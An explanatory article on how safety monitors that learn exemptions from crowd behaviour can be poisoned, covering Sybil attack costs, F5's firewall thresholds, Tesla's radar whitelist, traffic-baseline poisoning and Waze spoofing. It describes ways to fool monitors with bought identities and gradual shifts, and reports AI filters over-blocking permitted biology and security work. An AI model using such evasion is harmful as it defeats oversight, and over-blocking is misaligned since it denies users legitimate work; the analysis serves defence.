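# Poisoning of exception lists that safety monitors learn from crowds

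## How crowd behaviour becomes an exemption, and how the exemption can be poisoned

A safety monitor is a system that inspects inputs or actions and blocks, flags or refuses the dangerous ones. Examples include spam filters, web firewalls, automatic car brakes and chatbot filters. All of them make mistakes, either blocking a harmless item (a false positive) or letting a dangerous one through (a false negative). To limit false positives, operators give their monitors an exception list, also called an allowlist or whitelist, of items to leave alone.

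Writing such a list by hand takes experts and time, so many operators let the monitor infer it from users' behaviour. If thousands of people fetch the same message out of the spam folder, the filter probably misclassified it, and the operator can stop blocking it for everybody. An exception inferred this way is a learned exemption. The method saves expert time and often gives the right answer when users are honest. But the monitor only has data from accounts and devices, so a person who controls enough of them can produce the same pattern to get something dangerous exempted.

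### Why monitors need exceptions

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 true ones, so about 999 in every 1,000 alarms would be false. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alarm can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so the service would need more than 400 reviewers to check them all.

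The argument comes from intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins on computer systems. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of real intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught every intrusion but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, the share would fall to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that staff would then ignore the alarms altogether. This expectation rested on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, as no experiments on security staff existed at the time. The rate of false alarms therefore limits a monitor's usefulness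 far more than the rate of detection does.

The assumed 1% rate of false alarms is, if anything, low for language models. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes monitors with thresholds that flag 1% of one pool of harmless chat messages. At the same thresholds, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool. False alarms are also unevenly distributed. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tested monitors that read a model's internal activity, found that a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. People whose work is close to a dangerous subject are blocked most, though they have the best claim to an exception.

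Better monitors reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a filter that flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At a rate of 0.05%, the monitor in the example above would still raise 5,000 flags a day, at least 4,900 of them wrong.

An operator can also accept the false positives for a while. The AI company Anthropic did so in 2026 with its model Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filters block even though the company thinks they are probably benign. At launch the filters blocked nearly all questions about biology. In August the company rewrote the biology filter's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*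 (2026), this cut the number of biology questions that the system diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. None of this relied on crowd votes, but it took several weeks for one subject area, and an operator with millions of web pages, files or senders to judge cannot convene experts for each.

### From one user's response to a rule for everyone

Systems that learn exceptions from crowds differ a good deal in detail, but they share a sequence:

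1. The monitor blocks an item, warns about it, or merely records that it would have acted.
2. A user responds, by overruling the monitor or by carrying on as if nothing were wrong.
3. The operator's software gathers the responses of many users to the same item.
4. When the responses pass some threshold, the software treats the item as a false positive.
5. The exemption takes effect for everyone, including people who never met the item.

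For example, F5's web firewall relaxes rules that many visitors trigger. The threshold in step 4 is usually a distinct-source threshold, meaning the number of separate users, devices or addresses that must agree before the system grants the exemption. Without it, one person could obtain an exemption by clicking a thousand times. Step 5 is the dangerous step because the crowd's decision affects people who had no part in it, whereas a user who overrules a monitor on one machine risks only that machine.

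The response in step 2 can be an explicit or an implicit signal. An explicit signal is a deliberate vote, such as a click on "not spam". An implicit signal is ordinary behaviour that the system counts as a vote. For example, when a driver does not brake for an object that the car's radar has picked up, the system counts that as a vote that the object is harmless. Implicit signals are far more plentiful, since people give them without effort, but they are harder to interpret. The driver may have seen that the road was clear or may have been looking at a phone.

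Explicit signals can also mislead, because people click without reading. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for permission before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. To test how closely people were paying attention, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and insert one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the permission requests with an automatic check. Even with a generous allowance for both, the result suggests that counting approvals is an unreliable way to judge safety. These approvals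 affected only the tester's own session. If a system had pooled them, a large majority would have exempted a dangerous command without any attacker being involved, and a higher threshold would not have helped, because honest users were making the same mistake.

Systems also store exemptions in different forms. The simplest is a list entry, such as a file's fingerprint, a sender's address or the number of a firewall rule. Someone can read the entry, see when it appeared and delete it. Claude Code's users write such entries for themselves. Anthropic found that 49.5% of users active on the command line had done so by June 2026, and that some had entries broad enough to let any command through.

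In the other form, an operator trains a model on users' responses, and the exemption is stored as a small shift in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, rather than as a list entry. A language model's refusal policy, the learned behaviour that determines which requests it declines, takes this form. Such an exemption also covers items similar to those people voted on, sometimes in ways nobody intended. To withdraw it, the operator has to notice that it exists, then retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

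### Data poisoning and the Sybil attack

Data poisoning means corrupting what a system learns by supplying it with chosen data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. NIST's taxonomy of attacks covers trained models, but the idea applies equally to a system that only counts votes.

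Training data for a classifier consists of examples with labels, such as a message and the verdict "harmless". NIST observes that targeted poisoning is simple for an attacker who controls the labels, because the model will learn the desired label from several inserted examples. Researchers therefore mostly study the harder case, in which the attacker can supply examples but someone else labels them. A monitor that learns from its users lacks that protection, because a user who clicks "not spam" is supplying the label.

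Attackers can abuse implicit signals in the same way. NIST cites detectors in industrial plants, which operators retrain on data from normal operation because the readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected can teach the detector to overlook the real attack later. Axelsson had already listed this danger in 2000 as a standing problem of any system that learns what normal behaviour looks like. A distinct-source threshold can prevent one participant from teaching the system anything alone, but only if the system can tell one participant from many.

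In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions about resources and coordination that he considered unrealistic.

The proof starts from the observation that two strangers on a network can show directly that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone. A system might, for instance, send each a hard computational puzzle with a time limit. Douceur then derived four limits:

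- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. A machine 50 times as fast solves 50 puzzles in the time allowed for one.
- If the system does not test everyone at the same moment, even that ceiling disappears. The attacker passes one test, frees the machine and takes the next under a new name, as often as desired.
- Vouching does not help once the attackers are numerous or powerful enough. If q existing members can admit a newcomer, a group that holds q memberships can admit an unlimited number of invented ones.
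- If honest members admit newcomers at uncoordinated times, even the weakest attacker can multiply. With 1,000 honest members and 10 vouchers per newcomer, one attacker obtains 100 identities.

To avoid all four limits, a system would need participants with nearly equal resources, would have to test them all at the same time, and would need more vouchers for each newcomer than there are faulty participants. No monitor with a public user base comes close to meeting these conditions. The second limit matters most here, because a distinct-source threshold typically collects its votes over days or weeks, as users arrive.

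The theorem does not strictly apply to a mail provider or a car maker, because such a company is a central authority and could in principle check who its users are. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* treats trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but adds that the authority must make sure each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur gave no method for doing so. Many companies give an account to anyone with a working phone number. Others rely on identifiers issued elsewhere, such as network addresses, which Douceur also warned about. Those companies depend on how other organisations allocate addresses, and an unrelated technical change can suddenly make addresses plentiful. A cryptographic key built into a device is a stronger identity, though it shows only that somebody bought the device.

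### What an attack costs

An operator that cannot rule out false identities can still make them expensive. Let k be the distinct-source threshold and c the cost of one credible identity, meaning one that the system will count. An attacker who supplies all the votes pays about k × c, so the attack is profitable when the exemption's value to the attacker, V, is greater than k × c.

Margolin and Levine's *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* (2008) generalises the idea. It gives each application a critical value, and an attack is worthwhile only when the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the cost of an identity, exceeds that critical value. For a plain vote count, the critical value is k.

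The cost c can be low. Online platforms commonly text a code to confirm that a new account belongs to a person, and vendors sell these confirmations in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that in the year to July 2025 one confirmation cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and buyers must show photo identification. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At a 21% success rate and the average American price, a buyer who also pays for failures would spend about $1.24 per working account.

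However, a monitor may count only accounts with a history, which the attacker would have to build or buy. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of sellers by the security company DomainTools, found Google advertising accounts with established trust offered for £5 to €300.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker values an exemption at $10,000, and 40 honest users a day vote to release a different, harmless item that the monitor wrongly blocks.

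| Threshold k | Cost per identity c | Cost of the attack | Wait for the honest exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.26 | $260 | 25 days |
| 10,000 | $0.26 | $2,600 | 250 days |
| 40,000 | $0.26 | $10,400 | 1,000 days |
| 1,000 | $12 | $12,000 | 25 days |

When identities are cheap, the operator has to raise the threshold fortyfold to make the attack unprofitable, and at that threshold the harmless item stays blocked for nearly three years. An item with two honest votes a day would stay blocked for more than half a century. A high threshold therefore protects popular items but practically eliminates exceptions for rare ones.

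Making identities harder to obtain looks much better in the table, because honest users with established accounts wait no longer than before. The burden falls on newcomers, whose votes do not yet count. Friedman and Resnick (1999) studied this problem for online communities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They found that where new names are free, cooperation can survive if all newcomers, honest or not, accept worse treatment at first. If half of the 40 daily votes came from new accounts, the 25-day wait in the last row would become 50 days.

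The formula also overstates the attacker's cost, for two reasons. Some honest users will vote for the dangerous item by mistake, as the Claude Code testers did, and the attacker does not have to buy those votes. The attacker can also reuse the false accounts until the operator shuts them down. With h mistaken honest votes and n exemptions before the shutdown, the cost per exemption drops to about (k − h) × c / n. In the last row of the table, an attacker who gets 20 exemptions out of the same 1,000 accounts pays $600 for each, and the attack is profitable again. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for open networks that tie influence to a scarce resource: scarcity alone does not make more influence cost proportionally more, because the structure of the resource may allow a holder to replicate, delegate or pool it. Phone numbers are an example,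 since one SIM card can serve for hundreds of platforms, according to the Cambridge researchers.

So an operator who wants k × c to be meaningful has to work on finding and retiring false identities as well as on the threshold. Operators can also weight votes by track record or by agreement across groups, and some such schemes have proved limits on the damage that false identities can do.

### Why a wrong exemption is harder to notice than a wrong block

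Crowds also teach monitors what to block, and attackers poison blocklists too, for instance by reporting a rival's messages as spam. The two attacks use the same false accounts and much the same arithmetic, but differ in who notices them.

People who are wrongly blocked have a reason to complain and usually know whom to complain to. In November 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to look for security holes in the developer's own project, and the filters stopped the work after the first finding. The developer wrote a blog post about it, and two days later *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the post had gathered more than 500 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Cornelißen points out that this was a single experience, but it still made the news. A poisoned blocklist can affect thousands of such users, who may notice its errors and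 report them without being paid to.

This holds only where users can see the block. Fable 5 at first restricted some help with developing advanced language models without informing the user. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later decided to make those safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Users have little to complain about when they cannot see a block, so a blocklist loses much of its advantage when its blocks are hidden.

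When an exemption is wrong, the monitor raises no alarm, and only the attacker is sure to notice. Victims may also notice if the dangerous item is a fraudulent message, which they can see and report. But if it is a program that quietly copies files, or an answer that helps one person harm another, nobody who sees the monitor's decision wants to correct it.

Overall statistics do not reveal the poisoning either. Suppose that, in the example of 10 million requests, poisoning made the monitor miss all 100 harmful ones. Of the requests it let through, 99.999% would still be harmless, and its overall accuracy would barely change. An auditor who checked 10,000 of the passed requests at random each day would find a harmful one about once every ten days. NIST makes the same distinction among poisoning attacks in general. Attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in standard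 performance measures, while those aimed at a few chosen items are "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A false entry on a blocklist may last only until the victim's complaint reaches someone who can remove it. A false exemption prompts no such complaint, so it can last until somebody traces actual harm back to it. This affects the cost model because the attacker keeps collecting V for as long as the exemption stands, without paying for more votes.

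## F5's web firewall, which relaxes rules that many visitors trigger

A web application firewall is a monitor that inspects each request to a website before the site receives it. F5, a US company that makes equipment for handling network traffic, has sold one for many years under the name Application Security Manager. According to F5's *The BIG-IP Application Security Manager Part 2*, an introduction for administrators, the firewall compares every request with the site's set of rules, called a security policy, and records a violation if the request breaks one. In blocking mode, it then stops the request. In transparent mode, it lets the request through so that the administrator can see what it would have blocked.

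Some rules are attack signatures, patterns F5 has collected from known attacks. Others define normal requests by the pages that exist on the site, the file types visitors may request and the length of each form field. Both kinds produce false positives. In F5's *Exercise 4.1*, which uses a practice web shop, the trainee writes a product review and the firewall raises an alert. The shop submits reviews with a type of request called PUT, which the firewall's policy does not allow. The review is harmless, so the trainee adds PUT to the allowed types.

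A large site needs hundreds of such corrections, and more each time its developers change something. F5's Policy Builder makes them automatically, based on how visitors use the site. When enough visitors break the same rule, the software treats the rule as faulty.

### How the Policy Builder relaxes and tightens rules

F5's *Changing How a Security Policy is Built*, in the edition for version 12.1 of the firewall, divides the automatic process into three stages.

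In the first, "loosen", the software looks for behaviour that recurs across enough user sessions and IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) over a period of time. It adds to the policy the pages, file types and form fields it has detected, and disables violations that are "probably false positives". Disabling a violation turns the check off for every visitor to the site, so this step turns the crowd's behaviour into a learned exemption.

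In the second stage, "tighten", the software replaces broad rules with narrow ones. For example, if visitors have requested six file types, it deletes the entry that permitted any type and allows only those six. It also starts to enforce the signatures that nobody triggered. F5 calls the policy stable once it stops changing.

The third stage, "track site changes", runs indefinitely. When the software detects that the site has changed, it loosens the policy temporarily and tightens it afterwards. It infers the change from visitors' violations. According to F5's *Configuring How a Security Policy is Automatically Built*, the administrator sets how many sessions and addresses must cause violations, and over how long, before the software updates the policy. A new feature on the site and a group of visitors acting together can therefore look the same.

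F5's *Editing Web Application Security Policies*, a manual for the company's central management software, gives the default thresholds. It calls visitors "sources" and distinguishes trusted addresses, which the administrator has listed as safe, from all others.

| Stage | Traffic | Sources needed | Minimum period | Maximum period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen | Untrusted | 20 | 60 minutes | 7 days |
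| Loosen | Trusted | 1 | None | 7 days |
| Track site changes | Untrusted | 10 | 20 minutes | 7 days |
| Track site changes | Trusted | 1 | None | 7 days |

The firewall requires less untrusted traffic to relax a rule once its policy is stable than while it is first learning. The lower requirement helps a shop that has just launched a new checkout page, because the firewall may block paying customers until the policy is updated. But an attacker who arrives years after installation also needs only half as many addresses as one who arrives in the first week.

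These numbers vary. In a demonstration policy in F5's *Scenario #5*, the loosening threshold starts at 10 sources. Administrators can also choose a learning speed, and in version 12.1 the fast setting builds the policy from a single IP address. F5 intends that setting for sites with little traffic. F5's *Reference*, which covers a newer product line, recommends the slow setting where attacks are likely during the learning period.

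Not every customer uses automatic learning. F5's default template for a new policy starts in transparent mode and leaves all changes to the administrator. Two other templates, Fundamental and Comprehensive, combine automatic learning with blocking, and the sites that use them are the ones exposed to the attack discussed here.

### Trusted addresses

By default, one user session from a trusted address is enough for the firewall to relax a rule. The administrator is supposed to list only internal addresses that trusted people use, such as the company's testers. F5 employee Erik Novak, answering Wasfi's question *With the real traffic policy builder, is staging on by defaut?*, explained that if trusted traffic triggers an attack signature, the firewall treats the alarm as false and automatically disables that signature.

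An administrator can also trust every address at once. In its manual for version 17.5, F5 restricts this option to test environments where all clients are known to be legitimate. F5 warns that elsewhere the policy could be compromised, because the firewall would treat every request as legitimate and disable all violations as false positives. With this setting, the distinct-source threshold is one for every address, so any single client can cause the firewall to relax a rule.

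A short list of trusted addresses has a milder form of the same weakness. An attacker who takes over one tester's computer has as much influence as 20 machines outside the list, and doesn't have to wait an hour. The list removes the need to recognise false identities among strangers, but it makes the site depend on the security of every listed machine.

### What 20 addresses cost

In the cost model from the previous section, an attack is profitable when the exemption is worth more than the threshold k times the price c of one identity, which here is an IP address. If an exemption is worth $10,000 to the attacker and k is 20, an address would have to cost more than $500 to make the attack unprofitable. If k is 10, it would have to cost more than $1,000.

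Addresses cost far less than that, because criminals rent them out in bulk. A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely, and some operators sell access to their victims' home internet connections. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it had dismantled a botnet called 911 S5, whose infected machines had been associated with more than 19 million IP addresses, enough for 950,000 separate groups of 20. An attacker needs each address only long enough to send a few requests.

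Raising the threshold modestly therefore achieves little. On F5's user forum, davidfisher (2022, *ASM policy building*) wondered whether to require 30 sources instead of 20. This would lower the break-even price from $500 to about $333 per address, which is still far too high for the change to matter. Requiring 10,000 sources would lower it to $1, but few sites have 10,000 honest visitors a week who trigger the same faulty rule.

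The number of addresses is also a poor measure of how many honest people visit. An office of 500 employees may share one address, while a single phone can go through several in a day. If another machine relays traffic to the firewall, the firewall receives only that machine's address and counts a thousand visitors as one source. An administrator can configure the firewall to read the visitor's address from a label in the request, but F5 leaves this off by default because a malicious visitor may forge the label. If the firewall counted sources by forged labels, c would fall to almost nothing.

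Two things limit the attack. First, an exemption normally affects one site's policy, so it is worth only as much to the attacker as breaking into that site. This limit is looser for companies that share a policy among several firewalls. F5's *Central Policy Building* describes software that combines the suggestions from all of them. Second, an attacker might need several exemptions. In F5's training exercise, a single test attack triggered three signatures as well as other violations. However, the attacker could use the same 20 addresses to get every exemption, so the extra requests would add little to the attacker's costs.

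### Would real attack traffic meet the threshold?

In the 2022 discussion, davidfisher called it a misconception that the firewall blindly accepts whatever traffic it receives. davidfisher argued that an attacker who sends a single kind of attack would rarely reach the threshold, because the requests have to be spread over time. Salah (2022), in *ASM policy building*, disagreed, and considered automatic learning safe only while all the users were testers and developers. Salah advised anyone with outside visitors to keep checking which suggestions the firewall had accepted.

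davidfisher's argument is reasonable for ordinary attacks, but it assumes that the attacker isn't trying to influence the learning. Someone who tries a hundred attacks from one computer in five minutes counts as one source. By default, the firewall also learns from requests that the site answers normally, so an automated scan for a page that doesn't exist should not count towards an exemption, because it produces an error. For an attacker who is trying to influence the learning, the required spread over time adds a delay of one hour, or 20 minutes once the policy is stable. Neither side of the discussion offered measurements.

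A better defence is the violation rating, the firewall's estimate of how dangerous a request looks. F5's *Overview*, written for the newer product line, says that each proposed change has a learning score, a percentage that shows how close the software is to recommending it. The score rises faster when the violations have low ratings, so requests that look like serious attacks should need more support before they can relax a rule. This improves on counting visitors alone, because an attacker cannot change the rating by using more addresses. However, the rating applies only to requests seen so far, while disabling a check also lets through future ones.

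### Approval by an administrator

F5 also lets a person make the final decision. In manual mode, the Policy Builder only suggests changes, and the administrator accepts, deletes or ignores each one. In the newer product line, even in automatic mode, the software adds accepted changes to the policy but does not deploy them, so that somebody can review them first.

The protection this gives depends on what the reviewer looks at. F5 tells administrators to relax rules only for false positives and to distrust suggestions with high violation ratings. But it also advises them to consider accepting a suggestion that comes from many requests from many different addresses, provided the requests are valid. A reviewer who relies on the number of addresses is using evidence that the attacker has falsified. To do better, the reviewer has to know the site well enough to judge whether a real customer would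 send such a request.

Reviewing suggestions takes time and skill, and F5 acknowledges in its training text that this step gets "a little dicey" for a beginner. Later in the exercise, trainees accept all the remaining suggestions at once. This does no harm there, because the practice policy blocks nothing and most of the suggestions turn checks on, but accepting suggestions in bulk is an odd habit to teach. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people stopped the dangerous command less often late in a session, which suggests how the habit develops when requests keep coming.

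For sites exposed to the internet, the training text has a simpler recommendation: learn only from trusted addresses. The firewall offers this as an option for tracking site changes, though by default it learns from everybody. The administrator who opened the forum thread *F5 AWAF/ASM learning only from Trusted traffic?* could not find an equivalent option for the first week of learning, so they raised the threshold for untrusted traffic to its maximum of 1,000,000,000 sources. This stops untrusted visitors from getting rules relaxed, but it also gives up most of the benefit of learning from a crowd, because a handful of testers will not use the site in all the ways its customers do.

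### Shifting a traffic baseline gradually

The best-known measurements of this kind of attack come from *ANTIDOTE*, a 2009 paper by Rubinstein, Nelson, Huang and colleagues. It studied detectors that also learn from traffic, but that monitor a whole network for sudden floods of data. The paper used traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, a network that connected American universities.

The detector learns a baseline with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns responsible for most of the variation in a set of measurements. Let y be the list of traffic volumes on all the network's links at one moment, measured relative to their averages. The detector splits it into two parts:

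y = Py + r

Py is the part that the learned patterns explain, and r is the remainder. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a limit. A flood between two cities normally fits none of the patterns, so most of it ends up in r.

The attacker in the study prepares for a flood by sending extra traffic along the same route while the detector is being trained. Because this traffic varies a good deal and the method picks out variation, one of the learned patterns tilts towards that route. When the flood comes, the learned patterns account for much of it (Py), and the remainder stays below the limit. The detector has learned to exempt that route, although the exemption doesn't appear in any list.

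An attacker who could observe the traffic could multiply the share of missed floods several times by adding only about 10% to the average volume on the affected links. The researchers also tested a slower version, which they named the "boiling frog", against a detector that relearned its baseline every week. The attacker added a little more traffic each week, and each new baseline made the next increase look normal. This version took several weeks but could succeed with much less extra traffic at any one time.

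The study's defence changed how the detector measured variation. Ordinary principal component analysis uses variance, which a few extreme readings can greatly affect. The robust detector used a measure based on medians, which a minority of extreme readings can hardly move, and it set its alarm limit differently. Poisoning had little effect on its baseline, and it missed far fewer floods than the original detector under the same attacks.

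These results are old and don't transfer directly to F5's firewall. The Abilene detector measured the volume of traffic, not the number of senders, so one determined sender could poison it. The Policy Builder requires 20 sources. But both systems keep relearning from traffic that an attacker can contribute to.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), Kloft and Laskov later examined when that is dangerous for a simpler detector, which keeps a running average of normal traffic and flags whatever lies too far from it. They proved that an attacker with full control of the training traffic can move the average wherever the attack requires. If the attacker controls only a limited share of the traffic, or if the operator stops the learning when false alarms become too frequent, there is a strict upper limit on how far the average can move. Tests on recorded web traffic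 and real exploits agreed closely with the calculated limits.

Their first condition concerns a share of the traffic, whereas F5's default threshold is a fixed number of sources. Twenty sources are a tenth of the visitors on a site with 200 a week but only one in 10,000 on a site with 200,000, and they cost the attacker the same in both cases. F5 recommends the slow setting, which has higher thresholds, for large sites, but an administrator has to choose it.

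## Tesla's radar whitelist, learned from drivers who did not brake

In September 2016 the car maker Tesla announced a system that would count the drivers who passed an object without braking for it, much as F5's firewall counts the visitors who break a rule. The safety monitor was the car's automatic braking, which had to learn to ignore harmless objects, mostly road signs and bridges.

### Why a car that relies on radar brakes for bridges

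Tesla had built radar into all its cars since October 2014, but only to supplement the camera. In *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), Tesla said that a new version of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, would let the radar trigger braking even if the camera had detected nothing. Radar works through fog, rain and snow. It can also detect a solid object without recognising it, which helps with rare obstacles such as scrap metal that has fallen off a truck.

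The drawback is false positives. Metal reflects radar like a mirror, and a dish-shaped surface amplifies the reflection. A discarded soda can with its hollow base towards the car can look like a large obstacle. Tesla expected to prevent many of these false positives by reading six times as many radar objects and comparing snapshots taken every tenth of a second.

Overhead signs and bridges were harder because the car appears to be heading straight for them when a sign stands on a rise or the road dips under a bridge. Satellite positioning does not measure height accurately enough to tell whether the car will pass underneath, and by the time the slope changes, it is too late to brake.

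Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that without better radar data and learning from the fleet, each car would probably have braked for nothing several times a year. He hoped that most people would not experience this even once in five years, but said he did not have the exact numbers to hand (Electrek, *Transcript*). Even a few such events matter, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can injure people. Tesla's false positives were therefore a safety problem in themselves, unlike F5's, which lost a shop some customers.

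### How objects were to join the list

At first, the cars would not brake based on radar alone. Each car would record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects. Its computer would silently compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If "several cars" drove safely past an object, Tesla would add the object and its location to a whitelist.

Tesla did not publish the exact threshold, and Musk spoke only of "a few cars". According to Electrek's *Transcript*, he said the system would also store the shape of each object that caused a false alarm, along with its position. A car would then ignore an object of that shape at that point on the road, whether it was a sign, a bridge or a Christmas decoration hung across the street.

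A low threshold makes sense on quiet roads. If a different Tesla uses a country lane each day, a threshold of five cars would produce an exemption in five days, while F5's default of 20 sources would take 20 days. Roy (2016), in *Alex Roy Tests Tesla's Autopilot 8, Part 1*, put Tesla's data across all roads at more than three million miles of driving a day and expected the whitelist to reach the cars within a few months.

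### What an exemption changes in braking

Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars were to brake gently for objects that only the radar had detected. The force would rise with the system's confidence and reach full strength at about 99.99% certainty of a collision. An object on the whitelist would no longer trigger this braking, though the driver could still brake, and so could the camera system if it detected a danger. Tesla did not explain whether whitelisting an object lowered the estimated chance of a collision or removed the object from the calculation.

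A fatal crash in May 2016 shows the harm a wrong exemption could cause. Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a truck. Andrew Kouri, a former Autopilot engineer quoted in the forum thread *Frmr AP Engineer on Brown Crash*, said the car had mistaken the underside of the truck for a bridge. He believed a car with detailed, up-to-date maps would have braked, because the maps would have shown no bridge there.

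Kouri's argument supports tying exemptions to places. A general rule to ignore anything that looks like a bridge would also exempt some trucks, whatever road they were on. Tesla's list would exempt a bridge-like object only where several cars had already passed one, so a truck across an open highway would still trigger the brakes.

### What became of the list

*Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing* (Morris, 2016) reported that the new software did not immediately change how the cars braked. Tesla does seem to have built the list, though. By 2018, owners who had decoded the map files in their cars had found stretches of road marked as zones of false radar echoes, apparently with the height of each object. In 2019, one of these owners noticed that newer software had stopped using the files.

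Tesla then announced that Model 3 and Model Y cars delivered in North America from May 2021 would have no radar, according to Electrek. The US road safety agency stopped listing automatic emergency braking and three other safety features for these cars, and Fortune (2021) reported that Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" rating. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI, explained the decision at a conference, where he described training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video. For cars that still had a radar, Tesla's *Disable Front Radar Sensor* showed technicians how to disconnect it.

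Dropping the radar did not end false braking. Complaints to the US agency about sudden braking rose quickly in late 2021, according to the AI Incident Database's *Tesla Phantom Braking Complaints Surged, Allegedly Linked to Tesla Vision Rollout*. The timing fits the change to cameras but does not prove that the change caused the rise.

In July 2026 Tesla still described its Model 3 and Model Y for Europe and the Middle East as camera-based and without radar, so a whitelist of radar objects would have no use in them. It is unclear whether Tesla or any other car maker used a comparable list in 2025 or 2026. Tesla did later do something slightly similar to the whitelist. In April 2023 a hacker known as Green found that the company was using fleet data to correct its maps between updates (Walker, 2023, *Tesla supplements maps with fleet data between updates*; Armstrong, *Tesla Hacker Reveals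 How Maps Are Augmented with Fleet Data Between Updates*). Better maps help the driver-assistance system, but correcting a map is not the same as exempting an object from braking.

### How reliable the signal was

Not braking is an unusually strong implicit signal because a driver who fails to brake for a solid object in the lane hits it. Someone who clicks "not spam" on a fraudulent message, by contrast, may never suffer for it. Tesla also required that the cars pass safely, so each vote included evidence about the outcome.

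This also makes the signal hard to fake with real cars, even though renting them is cheap. If the threshold is five cars and each costs $150 a day to rent, the votes cost only $750 (k × c), and the cars could pass dozens of places in a day. But they cannot drive safely through a real obstacle, so they can only get exemptions for objects that are harmless at that moment. To exempt something dangerous, an attacker would have to falsify the data or rely on the scene changing later.

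Honest drivers could still produce misleading votes in two ways. First, they could steer around an obstacle instead of braking for it. Musk acknowledged that, with automatic steering off, the car could not tell whether the driver was about to move out of the way. If Tesla checked only for braking, it could have counted several drivers who steered around an object at the edge of a lane as votes that the object was safe. Tesla's phrase "driver action" may have included steering, but the company gave no details.

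A driver could also pass without braking by leaving the decision to Autopilot. Tesla counted passes whether Autopilot was on or off. When it was on and the driver was not paying attention, the car's own failure to brake became part of the evidence that braking was unnecessary. According to Roy, Musk attributed most Autopilot incidents to experienced users who had become overconfident. In these cases, the safe outcome was still some evidence, but human judgement added little to it.

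The whitelist's greatest weakness was that its entries could go out of date. Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes* noted in passing that the scheme assumed "the roads stay the same". A truck may break down under a whitelisted bridge, or builders may hang scaffolding from it. The stored shape might have helped, because a truck and a bridge together should reflect differently from the bridge alone, but Tesla published no tests of this. Its announcement also explained how objects were added to the list but not how they would be removed, so the exemption for Musk's Christmas decoration might have remained after the decoration came down in January.

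Tesla could have made whitelist entries expire unless new cars kept confirming them, which would be easy on busy roads. That would remove entries for old decorations but would not help with a truck that stopped under the bridge a minute ago, which only the car's own sensors could detect.

No attack on Tesla's whitelist appears to be on record. In a published attack on Autopilot from the same period, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab used stickers on the road to make a Tesla swerve towards oncoming traffic, and separately took control of the steering through Autopilot's computer. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla seemed to have fixed the flaws. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash had simpler options than poisoning the whitelist, since stickers can fool a car directly.

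### Simulated cars in Waze

*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) measured how easily an attacker can fake driving data in Waze, a Google-owned navigation app that estimates traffic from the positions of its users' phones. The researchers experimented on remote roads, usually in the small hours, and stopped if a real user came near.

On an empty road, one simulated car driving slowly was enough to create a traffic jam on the map. Where other cars were present, the researchers inferred from the displayed speeds that Waze gave extra weight to the majority:

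S = (M × larger group + A × smaller group) / total cars

S is the speed that Waze displays, M is the speed of the larger group and A is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose three simulated cars drive along a highway at 10 mph and two real ones drive at 65. The average is 32 mph, but Waze would display about 19. With two simulated cars and three real ones, the average is 43 mph and Waze would display about 56. The app showed a jam on a highway when the displayed speed was below 40 mph, so the larger group determined whether a jam appeared. In one test, three slow simulated cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes while two fast simulated cars, representing honest drivers, kept passing through.

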